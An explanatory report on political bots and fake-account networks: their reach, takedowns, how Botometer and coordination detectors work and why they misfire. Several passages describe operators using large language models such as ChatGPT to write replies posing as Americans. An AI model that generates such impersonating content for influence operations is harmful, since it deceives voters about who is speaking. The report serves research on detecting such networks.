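# Bots and fake account networks in politics: how far they reach and whether account shutdowns stop them

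## What are political bots and inauthentic networks?

Political bots are social media accounts that use software to do all or most of their posting, reposting, liking or following for a political purpose. Inauthentic networks are groups of accounts whose operators hide who is behind them. The two often overlap, but some bots are openly labeled as bots, and some fake accounts are run by a person who types every post.

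DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, lists governments, militaries, political parties, PR firms and mercenaries among the operators of inauthentic networks that she and her colleagues examined at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that has since closed. An influence operation is an organised, covert effort to shift public debate for a political goal. Spammers use much the same methods to make money, using political content to attract attention. In either case the operators usually want a message to look more popular than it is, so they have their accounts like, repost or reply to it, which is called amplification. Platforms forbid most of this. When a platform decides that many accounts belong to one network, it suspends them together in a takedown.

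### Automation, false identity and coordination

News reports often use "bot" for any suspicious account, which runs together three properties that can occur separately.

*Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines a bot as any account that is totally or partially automated. This includes "cyborgs", accounts that software runs until a person steps in, perhaps to answer a message. Other researchers would label the same accounts human, so bot counts from the same data can differ between studies.

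False identity means an account misrepresents who runs it. Coordination means people organise among themselves, for instance by each running several accounts or by posting at the same time. Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, stress that identity deception does not depend on whether the posts are true. A network can share accurate news and still deceive people about who is sharing it.

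An openly labelled bot is automated but has neither of the other two features. X (Twitter until 2023) requires automated accounts to carry a label and stay linked to a human-run account, according to its *About automated account labels*. X's examples are bots that find vaccine appointments or warn of disasters. A more political bot, the Gender Pay Gap Bot, replied to British companies' posts about International Women's Day with the companies' own pay figures.

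People can also run fake accounts by hand. In 2020, workers at the US marketing firm Rally Forge ran Facebook and Instagram accounts under invented American identities.

Most readers probably picture automated accounts that pose as people. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes a network of at least 686 such accounts on X, which used a large language model (software that generates text) to write replies as American conservatives. The replies occasionally revealed that they were automated. One, to Senator Sherrod Brown, included the words "I'm an AI language model trained by OpenAI". The same year, investigators searched 968 X accounts in a bot farm that the Russian state broadcaster RT had developed and Russia's Federal Security Service operated, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector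 Partners* (2024). Many of those accounts posed as Americans.

A campaign might ask its volunteers to post the same slogan at eight in the evening from their own accounts, under their real names. This is coordination alone, and most people would call it campaigning. The case is less clear if the volunteers hide the arrangement, because Appel and colleagues treat concealed coordination as a form of deception even when every name is real.

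These differences determine what a study can find. Researchers who search for automation will count the pay gap bot but may miss all of Rally Forge's workers, while those who search for accounts acting in step may flag the volunteers. Even if both searches worked as designed, neither would give a correct count of "fake accounts".

### How amplification is supposed to work

The theory goes like this:

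1. An operator publishes a message from one account and has other accounts like it, repost it or reply to it.
2. The platform's ranking software, which selects what appears in each user's feed, counts those reactions as a sign of interest and shows the message to more people. A hashtag may enter the list of trending topics for the same reason.
3. Some of the real users who now see the message repost it to their own followers.
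4. A journalist or politician notices the apparent groundswell and repeats the message to a much larger audience.

The first step is the easiest to observe. DFRLab's *Inauthentic Chinese X accounts amplifying Trump shooting and Biden withdrawal conspiracy theories* (2024) examined a network of Chinese accounts on X and identified ten that wrote original posts and 165 bots that amplified them. Most of the bots amplified a single originator. The most amplified originator received 1,938 reposts and quote-posts from the bots in the year to July 2024, or about five a day. That is a modest number, and it doesn't show whether the bots moved any post higher in users' feeds.

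Counting bots alone understates how much real users help spread bot content. In Fortune (2023), the propaganda researcher Samuel Woolley explained that operators build most bots to amplify content and few to persuade people directly. When a person reposts something from a bot, they pass it to their followers and make the ranking software more likely to promote it.

This process can fail at any step. The platform may suspend the accounts before they have much effect. Its ranking software may discount reactions from suspicious-looking accounts, or there may be too few reactions to affect the ranking. The bots may have hardly any followers except one another, so the message stays inside the network. Real users may see it and scroll past. Reporters and politicians may never notice it, or may check who posted it and decide not to repeat it.

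Accounts can also get round the ranking step by replying to real users. The 686 accounts that Linvill and Warren studied posted only such replies, so anyone reading a senator's thread might come across them. The accounts averaged about 24 followers each, most of whom were apparently fake, so posts on their own pages would have reached almost nobody. Linvill and Warren compare the replies to yard signs, because a passer-by who sees a few gets an impression of how the neighbourhood votes.

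### The ladder from activity to effect

Any step in the chain can fail to lead to the next, so a figure for the first step does not measure the last. The chain can be divided into four steps, shown here with what is known about the network of 686 accounts up to September 2024.

| Rung | What it measures | The 686-account network |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | What the accounts did | Over 130,000 posts |
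| Visibility | How prominently the platform showed the posts: views, feed ranking, trending lists | Several dozen views for a typical post |
| Reach | How many different real people saw them | Unknown |
| Effect on people | Whether seeing them changed what anyone thought or did | Unknown |

If the average were only thirty views, 130,000 posts would have collected about four million. Because one person can account for many views, those four million could come from a million users who each saw four replies, or from a much smaller group who follow political threads all day. A reply praising Donald Trump may also have had no effect on a reader who already planned to vote for him.

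Engagement, meaning recorded likes, reposts and replies, is hard to place on this ladder because public counts usually mix responses from strangers, which are evidence that somebody saw the post, with responses from the network's own accounts, which are just more activity. Low engagement is easier to interpret than high engagement, but it still requires some caution, since the 686 accounts were still getting views despite having received only 3,131 likes in total.

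A takedown in August 2026 shows how much a network's size can differ from its reach. X announced that it had found a Chinese bot farm of roughly 200,000 accounts, 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy at a time when many Americans were already angry about new data centres. TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that Darren Linvill, one of the two Clemson University researchers behind *Digital Yard Signs*, looked for the 200 and traced at least 59 accounts with zero engagement. A search for a hashtag from X's screenshots returned 90 posts, all from January. Linvill concluded that no real people had seen the posts, which is very likely right but is an inference, because people can read a post without reacting to it.

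Some of the same posts had appeared in OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), which describes operators, probably in China, who used ChatGPT to write as Americans from various backgrounds. DiResta notes that OpenAI, too, found no sign of meaningful spread beyond the operation's own accounts, and complains that politicians were soon talking as if all 200,000 accounts had been manufacturing opposition to data centres. X's announcement had drawn 3.2 million views, so news of the accounts seems to have spread much further than anything they posted about data centres.

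DiResta argues that in such cases "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". Her example is six networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 US midterm elections. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) got no likes.

### Where the evidence comes from

Much of the research on bots relies on classifiers, programs that learn from accounts already labelled as bot or human and then score new accounts on their public profiles, posts and connections. A classifier built to find automation can miss a person who operates ten false profiles by hand, and it also makes mistakes when judging whether an account is automated. It learns only from networks that somebody has already found. Cresci and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many undiscovered networks a platform hosts or what they look like, so nobody can draw a representative sample of bots to train on.

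Archives of suspended accounts give a much fuller picture of particular networks. Twitter shared its data on the six midterm networks with outside researchers, who could then read the posts and see how the accounts had worked together. But an archive contains only what the platform caught and chose to share. Outsiders also have to take much on trust, because companies usually don't release the IP addresses, login patterns and device data that link the accounts. Even that data may show only that a network operated from China, not whether the Chinese government directed it.

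Researchers need the platforms' internal viewing logs, which record who was shown a post, to measure reach directly. Appel and colleagues, a team of academics and Meta employees, used figures from these logs for Facebook and Instagram. Nearly all earlier studies had to estimate exposure from substitutes, such as who followed or mentioned the accounts. But researchers cannot use the logs to measure the audience of a network that Meta never detected. Meta also decided which accounts belonged to each network, and it had not preserved all the data. The logs don't record what viewers thought of a post.

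The remaining source of evidence is experiments. Researchers can show a message to some people, chosen at random, withhold it from others, and compare their opinions. Random assignment lets them separate cause from coincidence, which none of the other sources allows on its own. Researchers can also release harmless accounts of their own to see how a platform treats them. Cresci and colleagues mention neutral bots that researchers have used in this way to measure political bias. But experiments lack realism, because ten minutes with a mock feed is very different from a campaign that runs for months, and ethics boards are unlikely to approve a real covert operation against voters.

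### Less data since 2023

Platforms control most of this material, and since 2023 they have shared less of it. Twitter used to let academics collect posts in bulk for free through its API, a channel that lets one program request data from another. It ended that access in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). The closures interrupted many research projects, according to *Post-Post-API Age* (2025).

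Bot research suffered particularly badly because so much of it had depended on Twitter. Cresci and colleagues say free data had drawn most studies to that platform and away from others. Researchers now struggle to collect new examples of bots, while operators, who can manage their accounts from ordinary phones, carry on much as before. The sharing of takedown archives collapsed at about the same time. DiResta blames congressional investigators and others who portrayed contact between platforms and researchers as censorship.

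European law has restored some access. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give eligible researchers access to public data, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaching the Act. Of that, €40 million was for failures on researcher access, according to Bekavac and Palmieri's *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (2026). X has six months from July 2026 to put its remedies in place, including free access, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission accepted X's plan even though its advisory board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient.

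Even researchers who get access to platform data may find large gaps. Bekavac and Palmieri describe an audit that used test accounts to record what Instagram and TikTok showed users during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, then requested the same posts through the official research tools. Instagram's minimum follower count alone excluded 49% of the Instagram posts. On TikTok, between 17.7% and 23.3% of posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules, and the rate for political posts was roughly double. These gaps especially affect research on takedowns, which depends on the posts that platforms remove.

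The same law has a separate procedure for non-public data, which could in principle include viewing records. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that national regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them.

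## How do bot detectors work, and how often are they wrong?

Many of the published figures on political bots come from one tool, Botometer, which researchers at Indiana University have run since 2014. It scores Twitter accounts on how closely they resemble known bots. In May 2022, Gallwitz and Kreil counted 1,720 Google Scholar results for Botometer or its former name, BotOrNot (*Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, 2022).

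A detector like this can misclassify a person as a bot or a bot as a person. How often it makes each mistake depends heavily on whose accounts it is scoring, so it has no single error rate.

### From labelled accounts to a score

Botometer is a supervised classifier, so it depends on the labelled accounts it learned from. *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022) lists fourteen collections of such accounts used to train version 4. Some of the humans are celebrities, while the bots include fake followers bought from online vendors and accounts that identify themselves as bots in their profiles. In seven of the collections, people looked at each account and judged whether it was a bot.

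To score a new account, the software collects its 200 most recent tweets, along with tweets that mention it, and turns them into more than 1,000 numbers called features. Some features describe the profile, such as the account's age or whether it still has the default picture. Others describe the timing of the posts, their wording and emotional tone, or the account's friends and wider network. The software then uses a random forest, which is a large set of simple rules learned from the labelled accounts. Each rule uses a few of the features to classify the account as bot or human, and the forest combines these results into a score between 0 and 1. Version 4 has a separate forest for each type of bot, plus one for humans, and combines their results.

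An account with a score of 0.7 looks more like the known bots than one with a score of 0.3, but the score doesn't mean that there is a 70% chance that the account is a bot. A second figure, the complete automation probability (CAP), estimates that chance by combining the score with an assumption about how common bots are. According to Gallwitz and Kreil, the assumed share is 15% of accounts.

Botometer's makers advise against treating every account above a certain score as a bot, but researchers who want to count bots have to choose a cutoff. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (2020) mentions studies that used cutoffs of 0.25, 0.43 and 0.76. Pew Research Center chose 0.43 for *Bots in the Twittersphere* (2018) because it gave the most correct results on 206 accounts that a third party had classified by hand.

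The researchers who used the 0.25 cut-off, the lowest of the three, applied it to the CAP, which tends to give lower numbers than the ordinary score. In practice, it was almost as strict as a cut-off of 0.76 on the ordinary score. When Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tried both on the same simulated population, the 0.25 cut-off caught 29% of the bots and the 0.76 cut-off caught 20%.

Botometer needed fresh tweets for every score, and it stopped working when Twitter ended free data access. Public checks fell from roughly 520 a day in June 2023 to zero by early July, according to the tool's server logs, used in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026). Its successor, Botometer X, appeared in 2024 and is mainly an archive. According to *Botometer X Python API*, from OSoMe, the Indiana observatory that runs the tool, the archived scores use data from before June 2023 and come from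 BotometerLite, a simpler model that needs only profile information. Users can calculate new scores if they supply the data themselves (Indiana University, *Botometer Pro Api*), but the archive has no scores for newer accounts. The published tests of Botometer describe Twitter before mid-2023, so their error rates may not hold for X today.

### Why a decent detector can flag mostly people

Suppose a researcher runs a detector over 1,000 accounts, of which 150 are bots and 850 are people. The detector's recall, the share of bots it flags, is 80%, so it flags 120 bots and misses 30. It also flags 10% of the people by mistake, which adds 85 false alarms. Of the 205 flagged accounts, 120 are bots, so the detector's precision, the share of flagged accounts that are bots, is 59%.

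If only 20 of the 1,000 accounts were bots, the same detector would flag 16 bots and 98 people. Its precision would fall to 14%, although the software had not changed at all. The cause is the base rate, the true share of bots among the accounts being examined. When nearly everyone is human, even a small error rate among humans produces more flags than the bots do. As a formula:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

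| Bots among 1,000 accounts | Bots flagged | People flagged | Precision | Share flagged as bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 120 | 85 | 59% | 20.5% |
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% | 11.4% |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 10.0% |

A researcher who simply counts flags would report that about 10% of the accounts were bots even if there were none.

Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the share of accounts flagged, then dividing by the recall minus the false-alarm rate. With 11.4% flagged, (0.114 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) gives the correct 2%. But the correction works only if researchers know the error rates for these particular accounts. If the false-alarm rate were actually 5% instead of 10%, the same 11.4% would mean that about 8.5% of the accounts were bots, more than four times as many.

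The term "false positive rate" is used in two ways. Yang and colleagues describe a cut-off at which 10% of the flagged accounts are human, and call this a false positive rate of 10%. The term usually means that the detector flags 10% of all humans, which is much worse when bots are rare. In the example with 150 bots, a detector that flagged 10% of all humans produced a list of flagged accounts that was 41% human.

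### Politicians and self-declared bots

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested version 3 of Botometer on accounts that should have been easy to classify. The human accounts were the official accounts of members of the US Congress and the German parliament. Most of the bot accounts said in their profiles that they were bots, and many came from Botwiki, a catalogue of creative Twitter bots. They added 27 German-language bots and an older set of accounts that Botometer's makers had labelled by hand. They scored the 4,134 usable accounts every day from early March to early June 2019.

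They used a statistic called ROC-AUC to measure how well the scores separated the two groups. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen human, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.93 for US politicians against the bots and 0.77 for German politicians against the same bots. Only the humans had changed, so the software must have scored the German politicians' accounts as more bot-like.

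Botometer seems to have given some German politicians high bot scores partly because they hardly tweeted. Botometer's makers suggested that some of the accounts might be partly automated, so Rauchfleisch and Kaiser manually checked the 27 politicians with scores above 0.76. They found one whose Facebook posts went to Twitter automatically, while most of the others had been inactive.

The figure for US politicians may also make Botometer look more accurate than it is. Gallwitz and Kreil ran members of Congress through the tool in April 2018, with a cut-off of 0.5, and it flagged 47% of them. In May 2019 it flagged 0.4%. They suspect the developers had added these politicians to the training data in the meantime, in which case the drop partly reflects accounts the tool was trained on. The same may have happened to the accounts in Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's study after it was published. They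 report that version 4 performs better overall, but its training data include a collection of politicians and bots called "kaiser". If these are the same accounts, they can no longer serve as an independent test.

ROC-AUC doesn't take the base rate into account, so Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also resampled their accounts to simulate a Twitter where 15% of accounts were bots. With a cut-off of 0.76, precision was 59% but recall was only 20%, because the strict cut-off removed most of the bots along with most of the false alarms. With German politicians as the humans, precision fell to 24% and recall to 10%, meaning that about three in four flagged accounts belonged to real politicians and nine in ten bots went undetected.

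The scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27.2% of the newly collected bots scored above 0.76 on at least one day and below it on another, as did 7.4% of German politicians and 0.6% of American ones. A list of the bots in a debate would therefore depend on which day the researcher ran the software, though a study's total might hold steady if about as many accounts crossed that threshold in each direction.

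The operators of these bots were not trying to pass them off as human. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser expect covert political bots to be harder to detect because their operators do want them to look human. They still think Botometer can be useful if researchers check a sample of its classifications by hand for each new study.

### One question that nearly solves a benchmark

Such results are puzzling given the figures that developers publish. Yang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.99 for version 4. They measured it by cross-validation, training the software on part of the labelled data and testing it on the rest, so the test accounts came from the same collections as the training accounts.

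*Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) investigated what detectors learn from such collections. One of the most widely used, cresci-2017, contains 3,474 humans and 10,894 bots. Other researchers had reached nearly perfect accuracy on it with a deep neural network, a model with a great many adjustable parameters. Hays and colleagues reached an accuracy of 0.98 with one yes/no question. Calling every account a bot would have scored 0.76, so the question removed nearly all of the remaining errors.

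They found at least two questions that would do this, and one was about the word "earthquake". The human accounts in cresci-2017 came from an earlier project on using Twitter to detect natural disasters. Its researchers found people who tweeted about earthquakes and used an automated account to ask about their situation. The dataset counts those who answered naturally as confirmed humans. A classifier can therefore label almost every account in the dataset correctly by learning that humans talk about earthquakes, but that doesn't help it find bots in an election.

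Other datasets had similar quirks. In twibot-2020, checking only whether Twitter had verified an account gives an accuracy of 0.82, within five points of the best published model. The people who built that dataset had automatically labelled verified accounts as human. In a dataset from 2011, the date an account was opened is a strong clue, probably because the researchers caught spammers during one eight-month period and spam accounts don't last long.

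High accuracy from simple questions could also mean that bots really are easy to spot. If so, a model trained on one dataset should work on others. Hays and colleagues tested this by training a random forest on all of the datasets except one and testing it on the one left out. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bots and the share of humans that the model classifies correctly. Guessing would score 0.5. On accounts from the training datasets, the model usually scored between 0.75 and 0.80. On unseen datasets, it scored 0.55 for twibot-2020, 0.53 for a set of Italian retweeters and 0.52 for a sample from Twitter's public stream. It did well on three other unseen datasets, which Hays and colleagues attribute to shared accounts or similar collection methods.

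Simple rules were even enough to identify which dataset a bot came from when all the bots were of the same type, such as spammers. This suggests that each dataset contains the spammers a particular team happened to catch in a particular place and year, rather than a fair sample of spammers.

Hays and colleagues used only a few basic counts, such as followers and tweets, so that they could compare the datasets on equal terms. A tool with 1,000 features might work somewhat better on new datasets. But Yang and colleagues themselves warn that Botometer may be less accurate on accounts unlike those in its training data, which may well include accounts in a newly active political network.

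Cresci and colleagues think this critique is unfair. They object that Hays and colleagues built unrealistic detectors from clues tied to how the data were labelled, such as verification, and used them to make more general tools look worse than they are. But Hays and colleagues say explicitly that they are not proposing the simple rules as detectors. They use the rules to find out what is in the data, so they should be looking for clues left over from the labelling.

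A stronger objection is that one operator usually creates many bots for one purpose, so any sample of bots will have peculiarities that more careful collection could not have prevented. The people who built the datasets are therefore less to blame, but a detector trained on those datasets will still be unreliable.

### Are the bots in the studies people?

Gallwitz, a computer scientist, and Kreil, a data journalist, make a much broader charge in their 2022 paper, which concludes that studies based on Botometer have investigated only false positives and other artefacts of the method. In a 2019 newspaper opinion piece, *The Social Bot Fairy Tale*, they reported that Botometer had flagged as bots 60 of 515 accounts of members of the German parliament and a third of the staff accounts they checked at the German press agency dpa.

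Gallwitz and Kreil's main evidence is two hand checks. For the first, they repeated a study by Keller and Klinger, who had estimated that 9.9% of the Twitter followers of German parties were bots during the 2017 election campaign. Using the same cut-off score of 0.76, Gallwitz and Kreil got 51.8% in May 2019. A new version of Botometer may account for much of the increase, since Yang and colleagues warn that scores from different versions are usually not comparable. Gallwitz and Kreil then examined 109 of the flagged accounts, evenly spaced down the list, and found no bots. More than a fifth of the accounts had tweeted only once, which was enough for a score close to the maximum.

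The other check is harder to dismiss because a different team produced the list. Dunn and colleagues studied tweets about vaccines and shared the 197,971 accounts they had counted as bots. Gallwitz and Kreil sampled 132 of these, 11 of which no longer existed. Of the remaining 121, 116 showed no sign of automation, and a surprising number belonged to doctors, researchers and other professionals who used their real names. The other five were harmless, such as a feed of Dutch job adverts. At least two accounts were in the study because they had retweeted an appeal for a blood donor for a sick golden retriever that contained the word "vaccinations".

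Five bots in 121 is a precision of about 4%. The 11 missing accounts could include bots that Twitter had suspended, but even if all 11 were bots, precision would rise only to 12%. Botometer had flagged just 3.8% of the accounts in the vaccine study, so even a false-alarm rate below 4% was enough to fill the list mostly with people. Gallwitz and Kreil also cite two other teams that checked Botometer's flags by hand. One found no bots among 29 flagged accounts, and the other found one among 68.

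They also argue that the usual method is circular. The best cut-off depends on how common bots are, because calling an account a bot requires stronger evidence when bots are rare. A researcher who expects many bots will therefore choose a low cut-off and find many. Among the German party followers, lowering the cut-off from 0.76 to 0.50 would have raised the supposed share of bots from 51.8% to 67%. This objection is sound when nobody has checked the flags, but it doesn't apply when researchers examine random samples of both flagged and unflagged accounts, because they can then measure the error rates and correct the count.

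Cresci and colleagues reply that Gallwitz and Kreil condemn a whole field after examining one detector. Researchers have other methods, including some that look for groups of accounts acting together. We also learn little about how a detector performs on ordinary users by testing it on public figures, whose accounts are often run by social media teams. They also list cases in which bot research proved right, such as when platforms removed accounts that academics had identified or independently suspended accounts that academics had already flagged. Cresci and colleagues are partly defending their own work, since Yang and Menczer helped build Botometer and Cresci led the team that assembled cresci-2017.

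Cresci and colleagues' most specific complaint is about definitions. Botometer looks for accounts with any automation, while Gallwitz and Kreil were looking for software that poses as a person to manipulate opinion. They counted people who cross-posted through apps as human, which Cresci and colleagues say inflates the number of errors. It probably does, but only slightly. Among the 109 party followers, Gallwitz and Kreil describe eight who may have scored high because they cross-posted from Facebook or Instagram or used game apps that tweet a player's progress. Counting all eight as bots would give a precision of 7%. The 4% figure for the vaccine sample already counts the five accounts with automation as bots.

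The hand checks show that an unchecked list of flagged accounts can consist almost entirely of people, but they do not rule out bots. Gallwitz and Kreil say that the best guess for the number of bots among the party followers is zero, but a sample of 109 can easily miss bots that make up 2% of accounts. Two percent of the 270,572 accounts that Botometer flagged would be more than 5,000 bots. Botometer may also have missed some bots. In Gallwitz and Kreil's own tests in 2019, it classified 60.7% of the bots from Botwiki as human.

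Gallwitz and Kreil also wrote that they had not yet seen a credible example of a malicious bot posing as a person. The 686-account network that Linvill and Warren described, which came to light two years later, is a clear example.

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Cresci and colleagues call bot detection "nowhere near" solved. They tell researchers to check a sample of the results by hand, try several cut-offs and publish the list of accounts with their scores. Gallwitz and Kreil say people should ignore any claim about bots that comes without such a list.

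### Calling opponents bots

Checking by hand works only if people can recognise a bot, and some evidence suggests that their political views can bias their judgment. Wischnewski, Bernemann and colleagues (2021), in *Disagree?*, asked 151 participants to judge whether each of 24 Twitter accounts was a human or a bot. They expected people to be more suspicious of accounts whose opinions they didn't share, at least when the account was ambiguous, but found this only among participants with more Twitter experience, who are also the people most likely to volunteer a judgment about bots.

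Giving people a bot detector may not correct their misjudgments about bots. In a 2021 study from the University of Duisburg-Essen, participants who had access to one mostly used it to confirm an opinion they had already formed. *Not our kind of crowd!* surveyed 452 American Twitter users and found that they tended to associate the dangers of bots with their political opponents rather than see bots as a threat to everyone.

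On Twitter, "bot" became an insult. In *You are a Bot!*, Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023) collected 22 million English-language replies containing the word, posted between 2007 and 2022. They trained a language model to identify accusations and found more than nine million, with a steep rise from about 2017. They conclude that users mostly use the word to deny that the other person is human, and warn researchers not to treat accusations as labels for training or testing a detector.

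The people who label datasets are not usually arguing with the account they are judging, so their bias may be weaker, but nobody has measured how much of it ends up in the detectors. Hays and colleagues note that annotators often agree with one another, but people with the same idea of what a bot looks like will agree even when they are wrong. Some teams also discard the accounts on which their annotators disagree, which removes the hardest cases and makes detection look easier than it is. Cresci and colleagues recommend using several independent annotators and publishing the labeling rules, so that others can at least see how the team reached its labels.

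People who privately check whether an account is a bot seem to have better grounds for suspicion than people who publicly accuse one. Elmas removed bulk users from Botometer's logs, which left nearly 1.2 million checks that people made on particular accounts from September 2020 to June 2023. The median account checked was 1,418 days old, about twice the age of a typical active account. Handles ending in a long string of digits were barely more common among the checked accounts than on Twitter generally (9.6% against 8.8%), so people were not just picking out new accounts with odd names.

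Accounts that many people found suspicious had higher bot scores, and Twitter was more likely to suspend them. The scores are weak evidence that these accounts were bots, because they come from the tool whose accuracy is in doubt. The suspensions are better evidence because Twitter made those decisions itself, although it also suspends people for abuse, spam and other things they do by hand.

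## Can coordinated accounts be found when each one looks human?

Someone who runs fifty fake accounts by hand can give each one a believable profile and an ordinary posting rhythm, so a detector that scores accounts one at a time may pass all fifty. But accounts that exist to promote the same few messages will keep reposting the same things. Investigators therefore started comparing accounts with one another, looking for similarities too strong to be coincidence.

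*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a general method for finding coordinated accounts, tested on five kinds of coordination on Twitter. One involved usernames. People often change their usernames, but in March 2017, 23 accounts took the same name within five days, possibly to keep a persona active after complaints about it. Another six accounts passed seven names among themselves, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, apparently to collect political donations from both sides.

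A search for bots would have missed many of the coordinated accounts that Pacheco and colleagues found. Scores from Botometer or its simpler version were available for three of the five cases, and in two of those, most of the coordinated accounts had low, human-like scores. Given the tool's record, low scores don't prove that people ran the accounts.

### From shared reposts to a cluster

An investigator lists what each account reposted, leaving out accounts with too few reposts to judge, and then compares the lists pair by pair. This method needs no labelled examples of bots.

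The usual measure of overlap between two accounts' reposts is cosine similarity, which here runs from 0 for no shared items to 1 for identical lists. If every item counts equally, it is the number of shared items divided by the square root of the product of the two list lengths. Two accounts that each reposted four items, with three in common, would have a similarity of 3 ÷ √(4 × 4) = 0.75.

That looks high, but it may mean nothing if the three items were jokes that half the platform had reposted. Investigators therefore give rare items more weight. One common formula sets an item's weight at ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts in the data and n is the number that shared the item. Among 10,000 accounts, an item that 5,000 of them reposted has a weight of 1.1, and an item that only ten reposted has a weight of 6.9. The similarity then becomes:

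similarity = (sum of squared weights of the shared items) ÷ √(the same sum for all of A's items × the same sum for all of B's items)

| The three shared items | The fourth item on each list | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | Equal weight | 0.75 |
| Popular (5,000 accounts) | Rare (10 accounts) | 0.07 |
| Rare (10 accounts) | Popular (5,000 accounts) | 0.99 |

The investigator then links the most similar pairs of accounts. In a study of tweets about the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation in the Syrian civil war, Pacheco and colleagues kept the strongest 0.5% of links. The remaining accounts fell into clusters, and somebody had to read their posts to see what each cluster was doing. One reposted attacks on the White Helmets and another reposted support for them.

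This cut-off has an obvious weakness. There is always a strongest 0.5%, even among people who have never heard of one another.

### Tests on known operations

To measure how well the method works, researchers need networks whose members they already know. In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023) used 49 million tweets from Twitter's archive of state-backed operations, posted by accounts that Twitter had linked to China, Cuba, Egypt and the UAE, Iran, Russia and Venezuela. For comparison, they added ordinary users who had tweeted the same hashtags in the same periods.

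Luceri and colleagues first tried earlier researchers' cut-offs on five kinds of similarity: reposting the same tweets, sharing the same links, using the same sequence of hashtags, reposting the same people within seconds, and writing similar text. The results were close to guessing. ROC-AUC, which is 0.5 for a coin toss, ranged from 0.47 for similar text to 0.61 for shared links. Even when they chose the best cut-offs knowing which accounts were coordinated, it ranged only from 0.52 to 0.72.

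Two changes together raised the average AUC to 0.83. The first was to check whether an account had links to many well-connected accounts, instead of whether it closely resembled one other account. The second was to merge the five networks, so that any one kind of similarity was enough to link a pair of accounts. Merging helped because operations work in different ways. Hashtag sequences picked up 82% of the Cuban accounts but only 17% of the Chinese ones, while the merged network included at least 84% of the accounts in every operation. A classifier trained on the merged networks reached a precision of 0.96.

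The comparison behind that last figure may have been too easy. The 5,191 Chinese accounts had posted 13.8 million tweets, or roughly 2,700 each. The ordinary users in the Chinese data had about 46 each, because the dataset included at most 100 tweets per person. An account with thousands of tweets will overlap with far more accounts by chance, so the method's success may partly reflect the difference between busy and quiet accounts. Only about 6% of all the accounts in the study belonged to an operation, and precision would be lower in a debate where such accounts were even rarer.

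Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, calculate how similar two accounts would be if each had picked its items at random, given how much each one posts and how popular each item is. They simulate this 100,000 times for each combination of activity levels and count how often the random similarity matches the real one. In the Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts each had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. Chance produced a match less than 1% of the time for the quieter pair, but more than 90% of the time for the busier pair. Two accounts that have each used hashtags 500 times will typically score above 0.9 by chance alone, so a fixed cut-off will flag many people just because they post often.

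With this correction, the best version averaged an AUC of 0.75 across nine operations, with wide variation between them. It separated one Venezuelan operation from ordinary users almost perfectly and scored 0.97 on the Cuban one, but it scored 0.34 on one of the Iranian operations, meaning it tended to rate ordinary users as more suspicious than the operation's accounts. The test also left out about half of the operations' accounts because they had shared too little for the method to work. Someone searching for a new network would not know in advance how well the method would perform on it.

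A cluster of accounts that looks too dense to be chance may still be mostly ordinary users. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) tested whether pairs of accounts in data from 26 operations acted on the same items closer together in time than chance would explain. They used four definitions of chance. Some allowed for little more than when accounts were active, while the strictest also allowed for the burst of attention that any viral post gets. Under all four, their software found a significantly dense cluster in almost every dataset, whether or not that cluster was the operation. When they combined seven kinds of action, typically between 4% and 22% of the accounts the software picked out belonged to the operation, depending on the definition, and the rest belonged to ordinary users.

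They also calculated when a network is too small to find. Each pair of accounts gets a score for how unlikely its timing is, set so that pairs acting independently average zero. By their formulas, fast methods can detect a group of 500 among 10,000 accounts if its pairs average about 0.06. For a group of 100, the average must be about 1.0, nearly 18 times as high. The formulas assume a single uniform group, unlike real operations, but they help explain why small networks are harder to find.

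The choice of comparison accounts can change the conclusion. Luceri and colleagues thought their map of the operations might show cooperation between states. According to Iannucci and colleagues, Pantè and others re-examined such claims in 2025 and found no statistical evidence for them once they included ordinary users.

### Fans, activists and party members

When Pacheco and colleagues compared the hashtags that accounts used before the 2018 US midterm elections, the largest cluster on one day had 404 accounts. All of these accounts had tweeted through Backfire Trump, an app that sent President Trump a message calling for stricter gun laws whenever somebody died in a shooting. The tweets were automated and coordinated, but the accounts' owners had presumably chosen to let the app tweet for them in support of the cause.

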